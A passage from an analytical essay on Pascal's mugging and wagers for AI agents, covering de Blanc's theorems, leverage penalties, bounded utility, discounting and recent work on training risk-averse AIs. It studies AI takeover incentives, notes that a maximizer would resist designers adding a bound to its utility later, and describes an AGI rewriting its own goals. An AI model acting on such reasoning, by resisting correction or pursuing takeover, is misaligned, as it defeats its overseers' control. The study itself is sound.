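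He thought rival gods were enough to refute the original wager. But in the mugging, any remaining difference in probability between opposite possibilities would be multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 and would decide what the AI does.

### A wallet for 1,000 quadrillion days

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines Pascal meeting a mugger in a dark alley who has forgotten his gun. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise, so the mugger offers to return tomorrow with 2,000 times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the man has the 20,000 livres this would require.

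The mugger then claims magic powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers *and* will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only after hearing this number does the mugger name his price, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for the wallet. Pascal adds up happy days without any upper limit, and he values the wallet at one day:

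- Hand over the wallet: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 expected days
- Keep it: 1 day

Pascal hands over his wallet. He says he has been having doubts about the mathematics of infinity, and the mugger correctly assures him that the offer involves no infinities.

In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's number is too small to show the real difficulty. He would give a random stranger less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers, and at those odds Pascal should refuse. Pascal should refuse even an offer to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰) if the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits to specify, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But he could refuse an offer to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol) on the same grounds only if the story took roughly a googol bits to specify, and a very short program can compute a googolplex.

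### Very long but finite afterlives

A religion can make the mugger's offer by promising an afterlife that eventually ends. Suppose an agent's goal is to add up happy human days, and a religious life costs each person the equivalent of 5,000 of them. If a day in the afterlife is as good as an ordinary happy day, the shortest afterlife that would justify conversion depends on the probability:

| Probability that the promise is true | Break-even length of the afterlife |
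|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) | about 27,000 years |
| 1 in a million | about 14 million years |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | about 140 quadrillion years |

Jackson and Rogers compared simplified worldviews in which Plato's afterlife lasted 10,000 years and the Buddhist one lasted 100 trillion. The agent would reject Plato's worldview and accept the Buddhist one if it gave each a probability of 0.05%, but it would reject both at one in 10 quadrillion.

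The finite wager is in one respect more dangerous than Pascal's, even though its break-even point makes it look safer. With plain ∞, nearly every action tied for best. With a large enough finite reward, wagering outright has a higher expected value than a small chance of wagering, so the agent has a clear best choice. Hájek and Jackson count this in the argument's favor, since the argument is now valid and fits standard decision theory, but a designer would see it as a danger.

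Finite rewards also let a new religion win over an established one by promising more. A sect with a millionth of its rival's probability only has to promise an afterlife more than a million times as long. Hájek and Jackson observe that any random person in a stadium has some tiny chance of being a secret benefactor who would repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over, so Pascal should give his money to strangers. An agent that searched its own hypotheses for such rewards could adopt a religion that nobody has ever preached.

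### De Blanc's theorems

Yudkowsky had discussed the problem in 2006 with several people, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc, who then proved that it is not limited to any single mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a number into an unknown machine and gets a number back. The agent has tried a few inputs and is thinking about a new one, *k*. Its hypotheses include every computable rule that fits the results so far.

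His two main assumptions are that the agent's utility for the machine's output is computable and unbounded, and that a procedure can take any hypothesis's program and compute a positive lower bound on that hypothesis's probability. The universal prior has such a bound because a program of L bits gives its hypothesis a weight of at least 2^−L.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(*n*) be the largest output that any program numbered up to *n* gives on input *k*, leaving out programs that never finish.
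2. B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Suppose it overtook some computable function only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant would give a computable function F that is always above B. But one can write a program that finds its own number, *p*, and outputs F(*p*). B(*p*) must be at least as large as that output, so F is not above B after all.
3. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the machine. On inputs the agent has already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known results. On a new input, it runs program *n*, takes the resulting number, and searches for an output whose utility is at least that large in size. The search succeeds because utility has no limit.
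4. Use the floor to find a minimum probability for each of these hypotheses. One divided by that minimum is a computable function of *n*, so B overtakes it infinitely often.
5. Each time this happens, some hypothesis has a utility at least as large as one divided by its probability. Multiplied together, the two give 1 or more.

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, so trying *k* has no finite expected utility. Making a program ten bits longer can divide a hypothesis's weight by about a thousand, but no formula limits how much those ten bits can add to the payoff. With a bounded utility function, the sum always converges. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

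De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts and observes over and over, as AIXI does. The agent now compares policies, and its utility depends on the endless sequence of things it perceives:

| Utility has no limit | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|
| Above | +∞ or undefined |
| Below | −∞ or undefined |
| In either direction | Undefined |

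Experience doesn't help the agent, because the environments that de Blanc constructs predict with certainty everything it has seen so far. Bayes' rule therefore never lowers their probability.

### An agent with no ranking at all

No god promises the most, so an agent like this has no highest bidder to serve. It also cannot use its expected-value rule to choose any action, because converting humanity, building factories and switching itself off all have infinite or undefined expected utility. The ∞ in Pascal's matrix caused the same problem, but here no single hypothesis contains an infinite reward.

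In de Blanc's construction, the enormous payoffs occur whatever the agent does, but cancelling them does not make two actions comparable. For any two actions, the agent's list also contains environments that give such payoffs only after the first action and others that give them only after the second. These payoffs grow just as fast, so the difference in expected utility between the two actions is also undefined.

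A real machine would consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it could rank its options again, but the ranking would mostly reflect the largest payoff among those hypotheses. *Pascal's Muggle* describes decisions dominated by remote scenarios that affect 3↑↑4 people, which would in turn be dominated by even more remote scenarios that affect 3↑↑5 people. Each increase in computing power might therefore change which religion the agent favors, because it would consider more hypotheses.

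De Blanc's 2009 theorem may not apply to the paperclip maximizer, because he assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares this to caring about your perception of your family and not about your family. The assumption holds for an agent that collects an uncapped reward signal but not for one that cares about actual paperclips, though de Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some goals of that kind. He writes that the designer could also avoid the problem by shrinking the set of hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute, but he suggests that a bounded utility function is the simplest remedy.

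### Are bigger promises less credible?

A natural reply to the mugger is that the more he promises, the less you should believe him. Bostrom's Pascal reasoned this way about the 20,000 livres, then gave it up when he agreed to a single probability for every promise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who is more careful. He puts the chance of receiving *x* promised days of bliss at

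1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

However large *x* is, the offer is then worth less than a millionth of a day.

The mugger responds that whenever he promises *n* days, his Boss has 2ⁿ colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would name *n* days with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the 2ⁿ colleagues cancel that factor. Each possible value of *n* now adds *n* / (10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000)) to the sum. These terms approach a millionth rather than zero, so the total grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a chance of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing by a fixed number doesn't make the total finite.

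Pascal can switch to a formula that falls faster, but the mugger can then invent a more impressive Boss. The mugger can also fairly complain that Pascal keeps choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants. De Blanc's result limits this strategy for machines. A prior that covers every computable hypothesis and has a computable floor falls too slowly to offset the payoffs of any unbounded computable goal, so a steeper formula of the same kind won't help.

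Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for their running time and memory as well as their length. This would defeat the mugger, but it would also give the agent reason to think that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computing. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that a prior which penalizes large payoffs can still favor some long shots.

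Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, considers a different kind of doubt, about Pascal's own ability to estimate tiny probabilities. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. The true average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, whatever he guesses. If he guesses 10⁻¹⁶, a mugger who wants the bet to look worth 1.5 days will offer 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. That offer is really worth about 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse it. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, which is worth about 7,500 days.

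So Pascal should pay muggers who look like frauds and refuse those who look honest. An agent that planned this way would be more willing to give to an absurd cult than to a plausible church. A more realistic model of Pascal's errors has the same odd implication, and it discounts tempting offers only by a finite factor, so a mugger can overcome the discount by offering more.

### The leverage penalty

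The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why claims of large stakes should be improbable. If an event decides the fate of X people, only a few of them can be in a position to control it. *Pascal's Muggle* turns this into a rule that, before looking at any evidence, an agent should assign a probability of at most about 100/X to being in such a position. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Multiplying by X gives at most about 100 expected lives, whether X is a thousand or 3↑↑↑↑3, and the complexity of the mugger's story reduces that further.

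De Blanc's theorem also doesn't apply under this penalty. The penalty depends on the size of the payoff, and no computable function bounds the payoffs of all programs, so the probabilities no longer have the computable lower bound that the theorem requires.

The objection is that the penalty can make an agent unable to learn. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger offering to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You put the chance at one in a googolplex and refuse. The mugger then tears open the sky and displays the control panel that would save them. You still refuse, because overcoming those odds takes about a googol bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain only around a megabit per second. It will always be more likely that your neurons randomly rearranged themselves in a way that produced the scene than that the mugger is telling the truth. You would also have to reject simple equations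 that fit all the data on dark energy if they implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

The leverage penalty works better for less extreme numbers. Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that the reachable universe could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. On Hanson's reasoning, a mugger's offer matters in proportion to the evidence he gives for it, regardless of how many lives he names. Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind, but he sees no better prior than one that penalizes both complexity and leverage.

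The penalty applies less clearly to a religion that promises the agent itself a long afterlife, as Bostrom's mugger does, since only one person's fate is at stake. The agent could count moments of experience instead of people. It would then need a reason to think that the present moment is one of the few that decide the rest of its existence. The penalty is harder to apply to paperclips, because they have no experiences and an agent can hardly reason that it might have been one. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in the web of cause and effect instead of observers, which would cover paperclips. But the intuitive case for the penalty was that an agent is probably not the one special person in a crowd, and that case is weaker when the crowd is made up of paperclips.

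### The mugger who rewards refusal

A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause countless deaths outside the simulation, yet nobody avoids typing it. Paying the mugger could as easily kill people as save them. Another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

Hiller and Hasan develop the first commenter's idea into what they call the "many muggers" response. A stranger steps out of the shadows and tells Pascal that one of the other figures in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise. The mugger's trick was to mention only the remote possibilities on one side of the choice and leave out the matching ones on the other.

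Hiller and Hasan discount a remote possibility only when an equal and opposite one offsets it, so they don't ignore small probabilities in general. They think a driver should count the tiny chance that one trip makes climate change worse, because staying at home carries no matching risk.

They also deny that the mugger's claim to have magical powers is evidence that he has them. Someone with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet, unlike an ordinary swindler. If a real magician were a tenth as likely as a swindler to demand one, the demand itself would cut the odds that he is a magician rather than a swindler by a factor of ten. This inference is weaker against a religion that asks only for worship, since a god's power gives it no obvious reason to stop wanting worship.

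The weak point is the assumption that opposite promises have equal weight. Hiller and Hasan base it on Pascal's ignorance, but a universal prior can give them slightly different weights, as it did with the reversed gods, and a slight difference is enough for Yudkowsky's mugger. Pairing possibilities also becomes unreliable when there are infinitely many and neither the gains nor the losses have a finite total, because a different pairing can leave a different remainder.

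### Balfour's pint

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) presents a version of the mugging without magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a beer. He says that a secret group is about to release a plague that will end humanity, and that the brewery is developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives his £2 a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether humanity survives. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion. Since about ten quadrillion people could live in the future, buying the beer saves ten lives in expectation.

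Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason, and puts the chance at 99%. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days if a life is 20,000 days (the dialogue gives 200, apparently a slip). This is still worth more to him than the price of a beer, so he pays.

The mugger then tells Pascal that he will never be free of such offers, because everything he does has some chance of ending humanity. If he drives to one grocery shop, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the risks might as well be equal, because shopping there could also help humanity. The shop's packaging is a calming blue and its competitor's is an aggressive orange, so shopping at the blue one helps keep it in business, and some future leader who shops there may avoid a rash decision. The mugger answers that having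 a story for each shop doesn't make the two stories equally likely, and an expected-value maximizer must act on even the smallest difference.

Hiller and Hasan reject Balfour's conclusion because they think at least some of his risks do have equal counterparts. They admit that their argument works only where this symmetry holds. The symmetry is harder to defend here than in the alley, because traffic accidents and diplomacy have ordinary causes that an agent can investigate. An agent that did investigate would spend its time on remote side effects and give little weight to the groceries themselves.

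## Bounded utility and discounting as defenses

If an agent's score rises with every extra paperclip or happy day, a mugger or a god can always promise enough to outweigh the agent's doubts. The most direct defense is a bounded utility function, a scale of value with a finite maximum and minimum, which avoids the divergent sums that de Blanc found. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, can put a similar limit on the value of an eternity.

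An agent using either defense can still take religion into account. A ceiling on utility turns the wager into an ordinary bet with a break-even probability, so the agent's behavior depends on whether it thinks the afterlife payoff is more likely than that.

### The break-even probability

Let *B* be the distance from the agent's present position to the top of its scale, and let *c* be what an act costs if it fails. The most that any god can do is raise the agent's score by *B*. If the act succeeds with probability *p*, its expected gain is at most

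*pB* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*B* + *c*), which is close to *c*/*B* when the cost is small compared with *B*.

On the earlier 0-to-100 paperclip scale, factories score 60 and a missionary campaign scores either 100 or 59. Here *B* is 40 and *c* is 1, so the break-even probability is 1/41, or about 2.4%.

| Probability of Catholicism | Expected score of the campaign | Score of the factories | Choice |
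|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61.05 | 60 | Campaign |
| 0.05% | 59.02 | 60 | Factories |
| One in a billion | 59.00000004 | 60 | Factories |

The ceiling stops the agent that gives Catholicism a 0.05% chance from running the campaign, but not the one that gives it 5%. To stop the second agent, a designer would have to lower the ceiling until *B* was less than 19 times the cost of the campaign. That agent would then also refuse to spend as much on a 4% chance of the best outcome on its scale, even if that outcome was a cure for every disease.

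Some defenders of the wager already accept a finite prize and a minimum probability. Hájek and Jackson report that the philosopher Michael Rota recommends wagering on Christianity to anyone who is at least 50% confident in it. At 50% confidence, the wager breaks even if heaven is worth only as much as what a person gives up to live religiously, so a ceiling on utility would have to be very low to give Rota's reader a reason to refuse.

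Acts that sacrifice little utility have a much lower break-even probability than campaigns. If a prayer sacrifices a billionth of a point, an agent that gives the relevant god one chance in a billion should say it. But the total loss stays small, because a worthwhile act sacrifices at most about *B* times its probability of success. An agent that gives all the rival gods together a 0.05% chance will sacrifice no more than about 0.02 points for them, a loss its designer could probably accept.

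The minimum matters too, because religious doctrines can include hell as well as heaven. If hell scores 0 and the factories score 60, a threat of hell can change the agent's choice once its probability exceeds 1/60. A scale with a maximum but no minimum would leave the agent vulnerable to any threat, however improbable. No bound helps an agent whose dogmatic prior makes it nearly certain of hell.

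### Eternity at a discount

An agent that discounts multiplies each reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. If it can receive at most 1 unit of reward per step, the best possible eternity is worth

*S* = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

because everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so *S* = 1 + γ*S*. With γ at 0.99, eternity is worth 100 units. With γ at 0.9 it is worth 10.

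This gives the agent a bounded utility function, so the same break-even rule applies. At γ = 0.99, an agent that now receives no reward would give up 1 unit for a chance of heaven only if that chance were at least about 1%. The first 459 steps contain 99% of heaven's value, so its infinite length adds little. A heaven that began 500 steps from now would be worth about 0.66 units, less than a single good step today.

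Discounting guarantees a finite sum only if the reward per step has a limit. Suppose heaven gets 2% better at every step. Since 0.99 × 1.02 is greater than 1, each term in the sum is larger than the last and the total is infinite again. A mugger can also avoid almost all of the discount by promising an enormous reward on the next step. The weights must fall fast enough as well. If the agent gave the second step half weight, the third step a third and so on, even a heaven with a constant reward would have infinite value, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

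### Sin and the deferred penalty

One proposal uses discounting to recast the whole wager as an infinite-horizon decision problem, meaning a series of choices and rewards with no last step. Heaven becomes an endless series of payments, each worth *H*. If the first payment arrives one step from now, the series is worth *H*γ/(1 − γ), and wagering is worthwhile when

*p* × *H*γ/(1 − γ) > *c*

The proposal then replaces Pascal's single choice with a series of choices over a lifetime. At each step, a living person chooses a good or evil act and may die. If God does not exist, nothing follows death. If God exists, the person goes to heaven with a probability equal to the fraction of their acts that were good, and otherwise to hell, where they receive −*H* per step forever.

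Someone making a last choice before certain death might have a 1% credence in God and a discount factor γ of 0.95. A good act would leave a record that is 90% good, and an evil act one that is 80% good. If *H* is the reward for one step in heaven, eternity in heaven is worth 19*H* and eternity in hell −19*H*. The ten-point difference in the record then changes the expected value of the afterlife by 0.01 × 0.2 × 19*H*, or 0.038*H*. Discounting by one more step for the death itself reduces this to 0.0361*H*, so the evil act is the better choice if its immediate reward exceeds the good act's by more than 3.61% of *H*.

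With an undiscounted eternity, no earthly reward could justify the evil act. The discounted version explains why people who believe in hell still sin, much as economists explain crime by the delay before punishment, but it is less reassuring as a design for a machine. The same ten-point difference, settled fifty steps before death, would be worth only about 0.28% of *H*, so the agent has a reason to misbehave early. If the god accepted late converts, the agent would do best to delay worship for as long as it safely could.

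The model also takes the discount rate from human impatience, which a machine lacks unless someone programs it in. A designer might instead justify the discount factor γ by the risk of shutdown, since an agent with a 1% chance of being switched off at each step should give later rewards less weight. There is no such risk in heaven, so an agent that discounted only for that risk would assign infinite value to a guaranteed eternity there.

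### What a ceiling costs

A bounded utility function has to flatten out eventually, after which the agent barely distinguishes large outcomes from much larger ones. Suppose an agent scores a world containing *n* happy lives as 100 × (1 − *e*^(−*n*/1,000,000,000)). The first billion lives are worth 63 points, while going from ten billion to twenty billion adds less than 0.005 points. In a world of twenty billion people, this agent would let ten billion die for certain rather than accept a one-in-20,000 risk of losing everyone.

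A designer could move the flat part further out by raising the ceiling, but the goal doesn't determine how far. If the paperclip scale left 4,000 points above the factories instead of 40, the break-even probability would drop from 2.4% to 0.025%, and the agent with a 0.05% credence in Catholicism would go back to evangelizing. Whether the agent tries to convert the world would then depend on a number that someone chose for convenience.

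The discount rate is just as arbitrary, and its effect depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, an eternity of full reward is worth the same as 100 undiscounted steps of it, which is a century for an agent that acts once a year but ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

Discounting also makes the agent neglect real outcomes in the far future along with imaginary ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life today counts as much as about 23,000 lives a thousand years from now. An agent choosing where to bury nuclear waste would therefore accept a leak that killed 20,000 people then to save one person today. It would give those people less weight only because they live later, though they are just as real as the person it saves.

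Philosophers disagree about whether utility is bounded. Hájek and Jackson list Hardin and Joyce among those who insist that it is, and Fishburn, Nover and Hájek, and Russell and Isaacs among those who defend unbounded utility. They also cite Beckstead and Thomas, who argue that an agent can avoid such long shots only by being implausibly cautious or having circular preferences.

### An agent unsure of its own values

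A designer who can't settle that disagreement might leave the agent to work out what people value. The agent could then be unsure whether its utility function is bounded, and the defense fails if the agent gives even a small probability to an unbounded one.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a bounded scale, on which a religious campaign with a one-in-a-billion chance of success loses 1 point. It gives the remaining 1% to a scale that adds a point for every happy day without limit, and the religion promises 10¹⁵ days. If the agent averages the two scales, the campaign is worth

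(0.99 × −1) + (0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵) ≈ 9,999

The agent runs the campaign even though it is 99% sure that its true values count against doing so. If its confidence in the bounded scale rose to 99.9999%, it would still run the campaign if the religion promised enough additional days. This is Pascal's argument, except that the agent doubts the value of what God offers as well as God's existence.

The result depends on the agent treating a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other. The agent could avoid this comparison by acting only on the scale it considers most probable. That would block the campaign here, but if the agent were 51% confident in the bounded scale and 49% confident in the unbounded one, a shift of just over one percentage point would make it act on the unbounded scale. The agent could also use a bargaining or voting procedure to weigh the two scales, but its designer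 would then be replacing expected-value maximization with a different decision rule.

### Changing one's own utility function

An agent whose utility function has no upper bound might give itself one. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an artificial general intelligence (an AI with general abilities like a human's or greater) that wants only paperclips. A stranger claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. The AI would comply even if it thought the probability that the stranger was telling the truth was only 10⁻¹². It might therefore change its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximizes utility.

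This would be an unusual thing for a maximizer to do. An AI that is deciding whether to switch from paperclips to thumbtacks judges the switch by its present goal, and a thumbtack maximizer would make fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI will generally want to change its goal only if three conditions hold:

1. It expects the change to bring a better result by its old goal.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
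3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Immunity to mugging can meet these conditions because a mugger who can see that the AI will never pay has little reason to threaten it. The benefit comes from deterrence, so the timing of the change matters.

Suppose a mugger is sure to threaten the AI as it stands. The threat would destroy *N* paperclips, it has probability *p* of being genuine, and the AI can avert it by paying *c*. If the AI makes itself immune first, the mugger still makes the threat with probability *d*, and the AI refuses. By the old goal, staying the same costs *c* and changing costs *d* × *p* × *N*. The change is therefore worthwhile only if

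*d* < *c*/(*pN*)

With *p* at 10⁻¹², *c* at 1,000 paperclips and *N* at 10²⁰, the chance that the mugger threatens anyway must be below one in 100,000 for the AI to gain by becoming an agent that refuses. If *N* is 10³⁰, the chance must be below one in a quadrillion. The same expected-value reasoning that leads the AI to pay therefore also counts against becoming an agent that refuses. The case for changing is stronger if a reputation for paying would attract more muggers, some of whom might be genuine and carry out their threats even after being paid.

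Once the mugger has made the threat, *d* is 1. The expected loss from refusing is *pN*, which is more than *c*, so the AI should pay, given its present goal. It might then change itself to deter the next mugger, but a maximizer has no reason to make itself immune to a threat it has already received, unless the mugger would notice the change and withdraw the threat.

Pascal's own argument gives the AI even less reason to change. Changing would not deter a god who punishes unbelief as a matter of justice. Heaven is also a promised reward, and an agent that expects to gain from such offers wants to remain willing to accept them. The same reasoning suggests that a maximizer with unbounded utility would resist designers who tried to add a bound later, since the bounded agent would pass up gambles that the present agent values. A designer who wants a bound should therefore build it in from the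 start.

The change is hard to specify. Miller and colleagues point out that it is difficult to write a general rule against giving in to blackmail that distinguishes a blackmailer from a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Other agents may also suspect the AI of hiding a mechanism that will later restore its old goal, which would weaken the deterrent.

One suggestion is that an AI whose goal is to send as many souls as possible to heaven might abandon that goal after figuring out that heaven doesn't exist. An expected-value maximizer might never do so, because each soul would still add expected value unless the AI gave heaven a probability of exactly zero.

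### Training agents to be risk-averse

Designers of present AI systems don't write utility functions by hand, so they would have to instill a ceiling through training. A proposal from June 2026 would do this for a different purpose. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, want developers to be able to pay AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goals, so that those systems prefer a modest salary to an attempt at taking over the world. A system that valued every dollar equally would demand a large share of the universe. They therefore recommend training systems toward the utility function

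*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*)

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and α (alpha) sets how quickly it loses interest in more. No amount of wealth can push *u* above 1. With α at 0.01, the system prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

Their reason for wanting a ceiling is close to Pascal's problem. Without one, some possible payoff from rebellion would always be large enough to make the system rebel, however low its chance of success. The function also limits what the system would pay for a chance *p* of infinite wealth. The most it would give up is −ln(1 − *p*)/α dollars:

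| Probability of infinite wealth | Highest price at α = 0.01 | Highest price at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.13 | about $51,300 |
| 0.05% | 5 cents | about $500 |
| One in a billion | a hundred-thousandth of a cent | a tenth of a cent |

These prices stay the same however rich the system becomes. Thornley and MacAskill think the lower value of α would also work, although developers would then have to offer about $3.94 million instead of $394. A much higher value would cause a different problem, because the system would prefer a near-certain chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

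They also expect the system to keep these preferences after reflecting on them, because it has no obvious reason, by its own standards, to remove the ceiling. It still maximizes expected utility, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look acceptable, and repeating a gamble many times doesn't make it more attractive to the system.

However, limiting how much a system values resources doesn't necessarily limit how much it values salvation. If a system values paperclips and every dollar buys one more, a ceiling on the value of dollars also caps the value of paperclips. But money doesn't buy places in heaven at a fixed price, so a system could stop valuing extra money after the first few hundred dollars and still give every additional saved soul full value.

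### Threats without a floor

The recommended utility function has a maximum but no minimum. Thornley and MacAskill illustrate this with a system whose utility increases with the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. With α at 0.01, the system would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

A religion that threatens hell could easily exploit this. If an ordinary maximizer became ten times more doubtful, the threat would have to become ten times larger. For this system, the threat would only need to grow by about 230 red paperclips, because the harm rises exponentially with their number. A threat of 10,000 red paperclips would outweigh every possible gain at any probability above about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Such training could therefore produce an agent that ignores promises of heaven but is extremely sensitive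 to threats of hell. A system that cared only about its own bank balance, and could not go into debt, would be safer because its losses would be limited.

Thornley and MacAskill answer a related worry by arguing that such a system cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it. A salary that buys a few hundred blue paperclips would remove most of the harm from a disaster of any finite size. If the system is more than 90% confident that it could receive and spend its pay even in a catastrophe, it will follow instructions that multiply the risk of one by about ten. It would need to be more than 99.9% confident to accept a thousandfold increase. The risk of a hell that punishes only disobedience might rise by far more than that, and a salary is probably hard to spend there.

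The danger is greatest for a system that cares about human welfare. They warn that such a system might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of a worse fate. Hell is such a fate, and every birth adds another person who might go there. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximizing welfare.

### What the first experiments found

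Developers can train a system only on small gambles, so a ceiling on utility has to hold for stakes far beyond anything in training. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on astronomically high ones. The untrained model took the safe option 2% of the time. Training on example answers raised this to about 70%, and other methods reached 52% and 39%. Even at 70%, a few repeated offers would probably be enough to get the model to take a long shot. The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

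In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a short first-person statement of character that included the target utility function. Instead of training four models on correct answers, they trained them to behave as if this statement were always in front of them. The training situations did not use the test's format of two options with stated probabilities. When they changed the test's format, the two Qwen models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing favorable gambles in every test close to the break-even point.

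Some versions of the statement list sample values, which show that utility has no lower bound. On their scale, which has a maximum of 0, having $100 is worth about −0.37, having $1,000 about −0.00005, and losing $500 about −148. A model that learned these values faithfully would have almost nothing left to gain from a god's rewards but a great deal to lose from its punishments.

The tests involved money, computing time and lives saved, but not an afterlife. In the Gemma models, which showed the clearest effect, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to lives saved, the closest of these to saving souls. As a side effect, all four models also came to favor sooner rewards over later ones, which would make them discount rewards in an afterlife slightly.

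## Ignoring tiny probabilities and the case for fanaticism

A ceiling on utility stops the wager by changing what the agent values. A designer could instead leave the agent's values alone and tell it to ignore very small probabilities. Both methods reject fanaticism, and some philosophers think that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it.

### What a fanatic accepts

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines the view by comparing two options:

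- Safe: a finite value *v* for certain
- Risky: a finite value *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise

Fanaticism is the claim that for every guaranteed value *v*, and every probability ε above zero, there is some value *V* large enough that an ε chance of *V* is better than *v* for certain. Under a mirror-image principle for threats, a fanatic would accept a sure loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.

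The *V* that a fanatic demands depends on ε, so a fanatic can turn down any particular finite offer if its probability is low enough. The paperclip maximizer, for example, would refuse to give up 10 paperclips for a one-in-a-million chance of 5 million, but it could never refuse Pascal's infinite reward on those grounds.

However, a fanatic also has to accept Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give a short proof in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Fanaticism implies that, for any sure finite good and any tiny probability *p*, a chance *p* of some large finite reward is better than the sure good. Heaven is better than that finite reward, so the same chance *p* of heaven is also better than the sure good. The proof doesn't use expected value, so an agent that adopts a different decision rule still has to accept the wager if the new rule is fanatical.

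An agent that put a ceiling on the value of everything finite, but still ranked heaven above all of it, would accept the wager without being a fanatic.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making new offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

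| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. The exact numbers don't matter. If each trade slightly lowers the probability of the payoff and increases its size enough to be attractive, a long series of trades turns a sure payoff into a very unlikely one.

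You can respond in three ways. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. You can refuse some trade along the way, however much the devil adds to the payoff, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. This last response rejects transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

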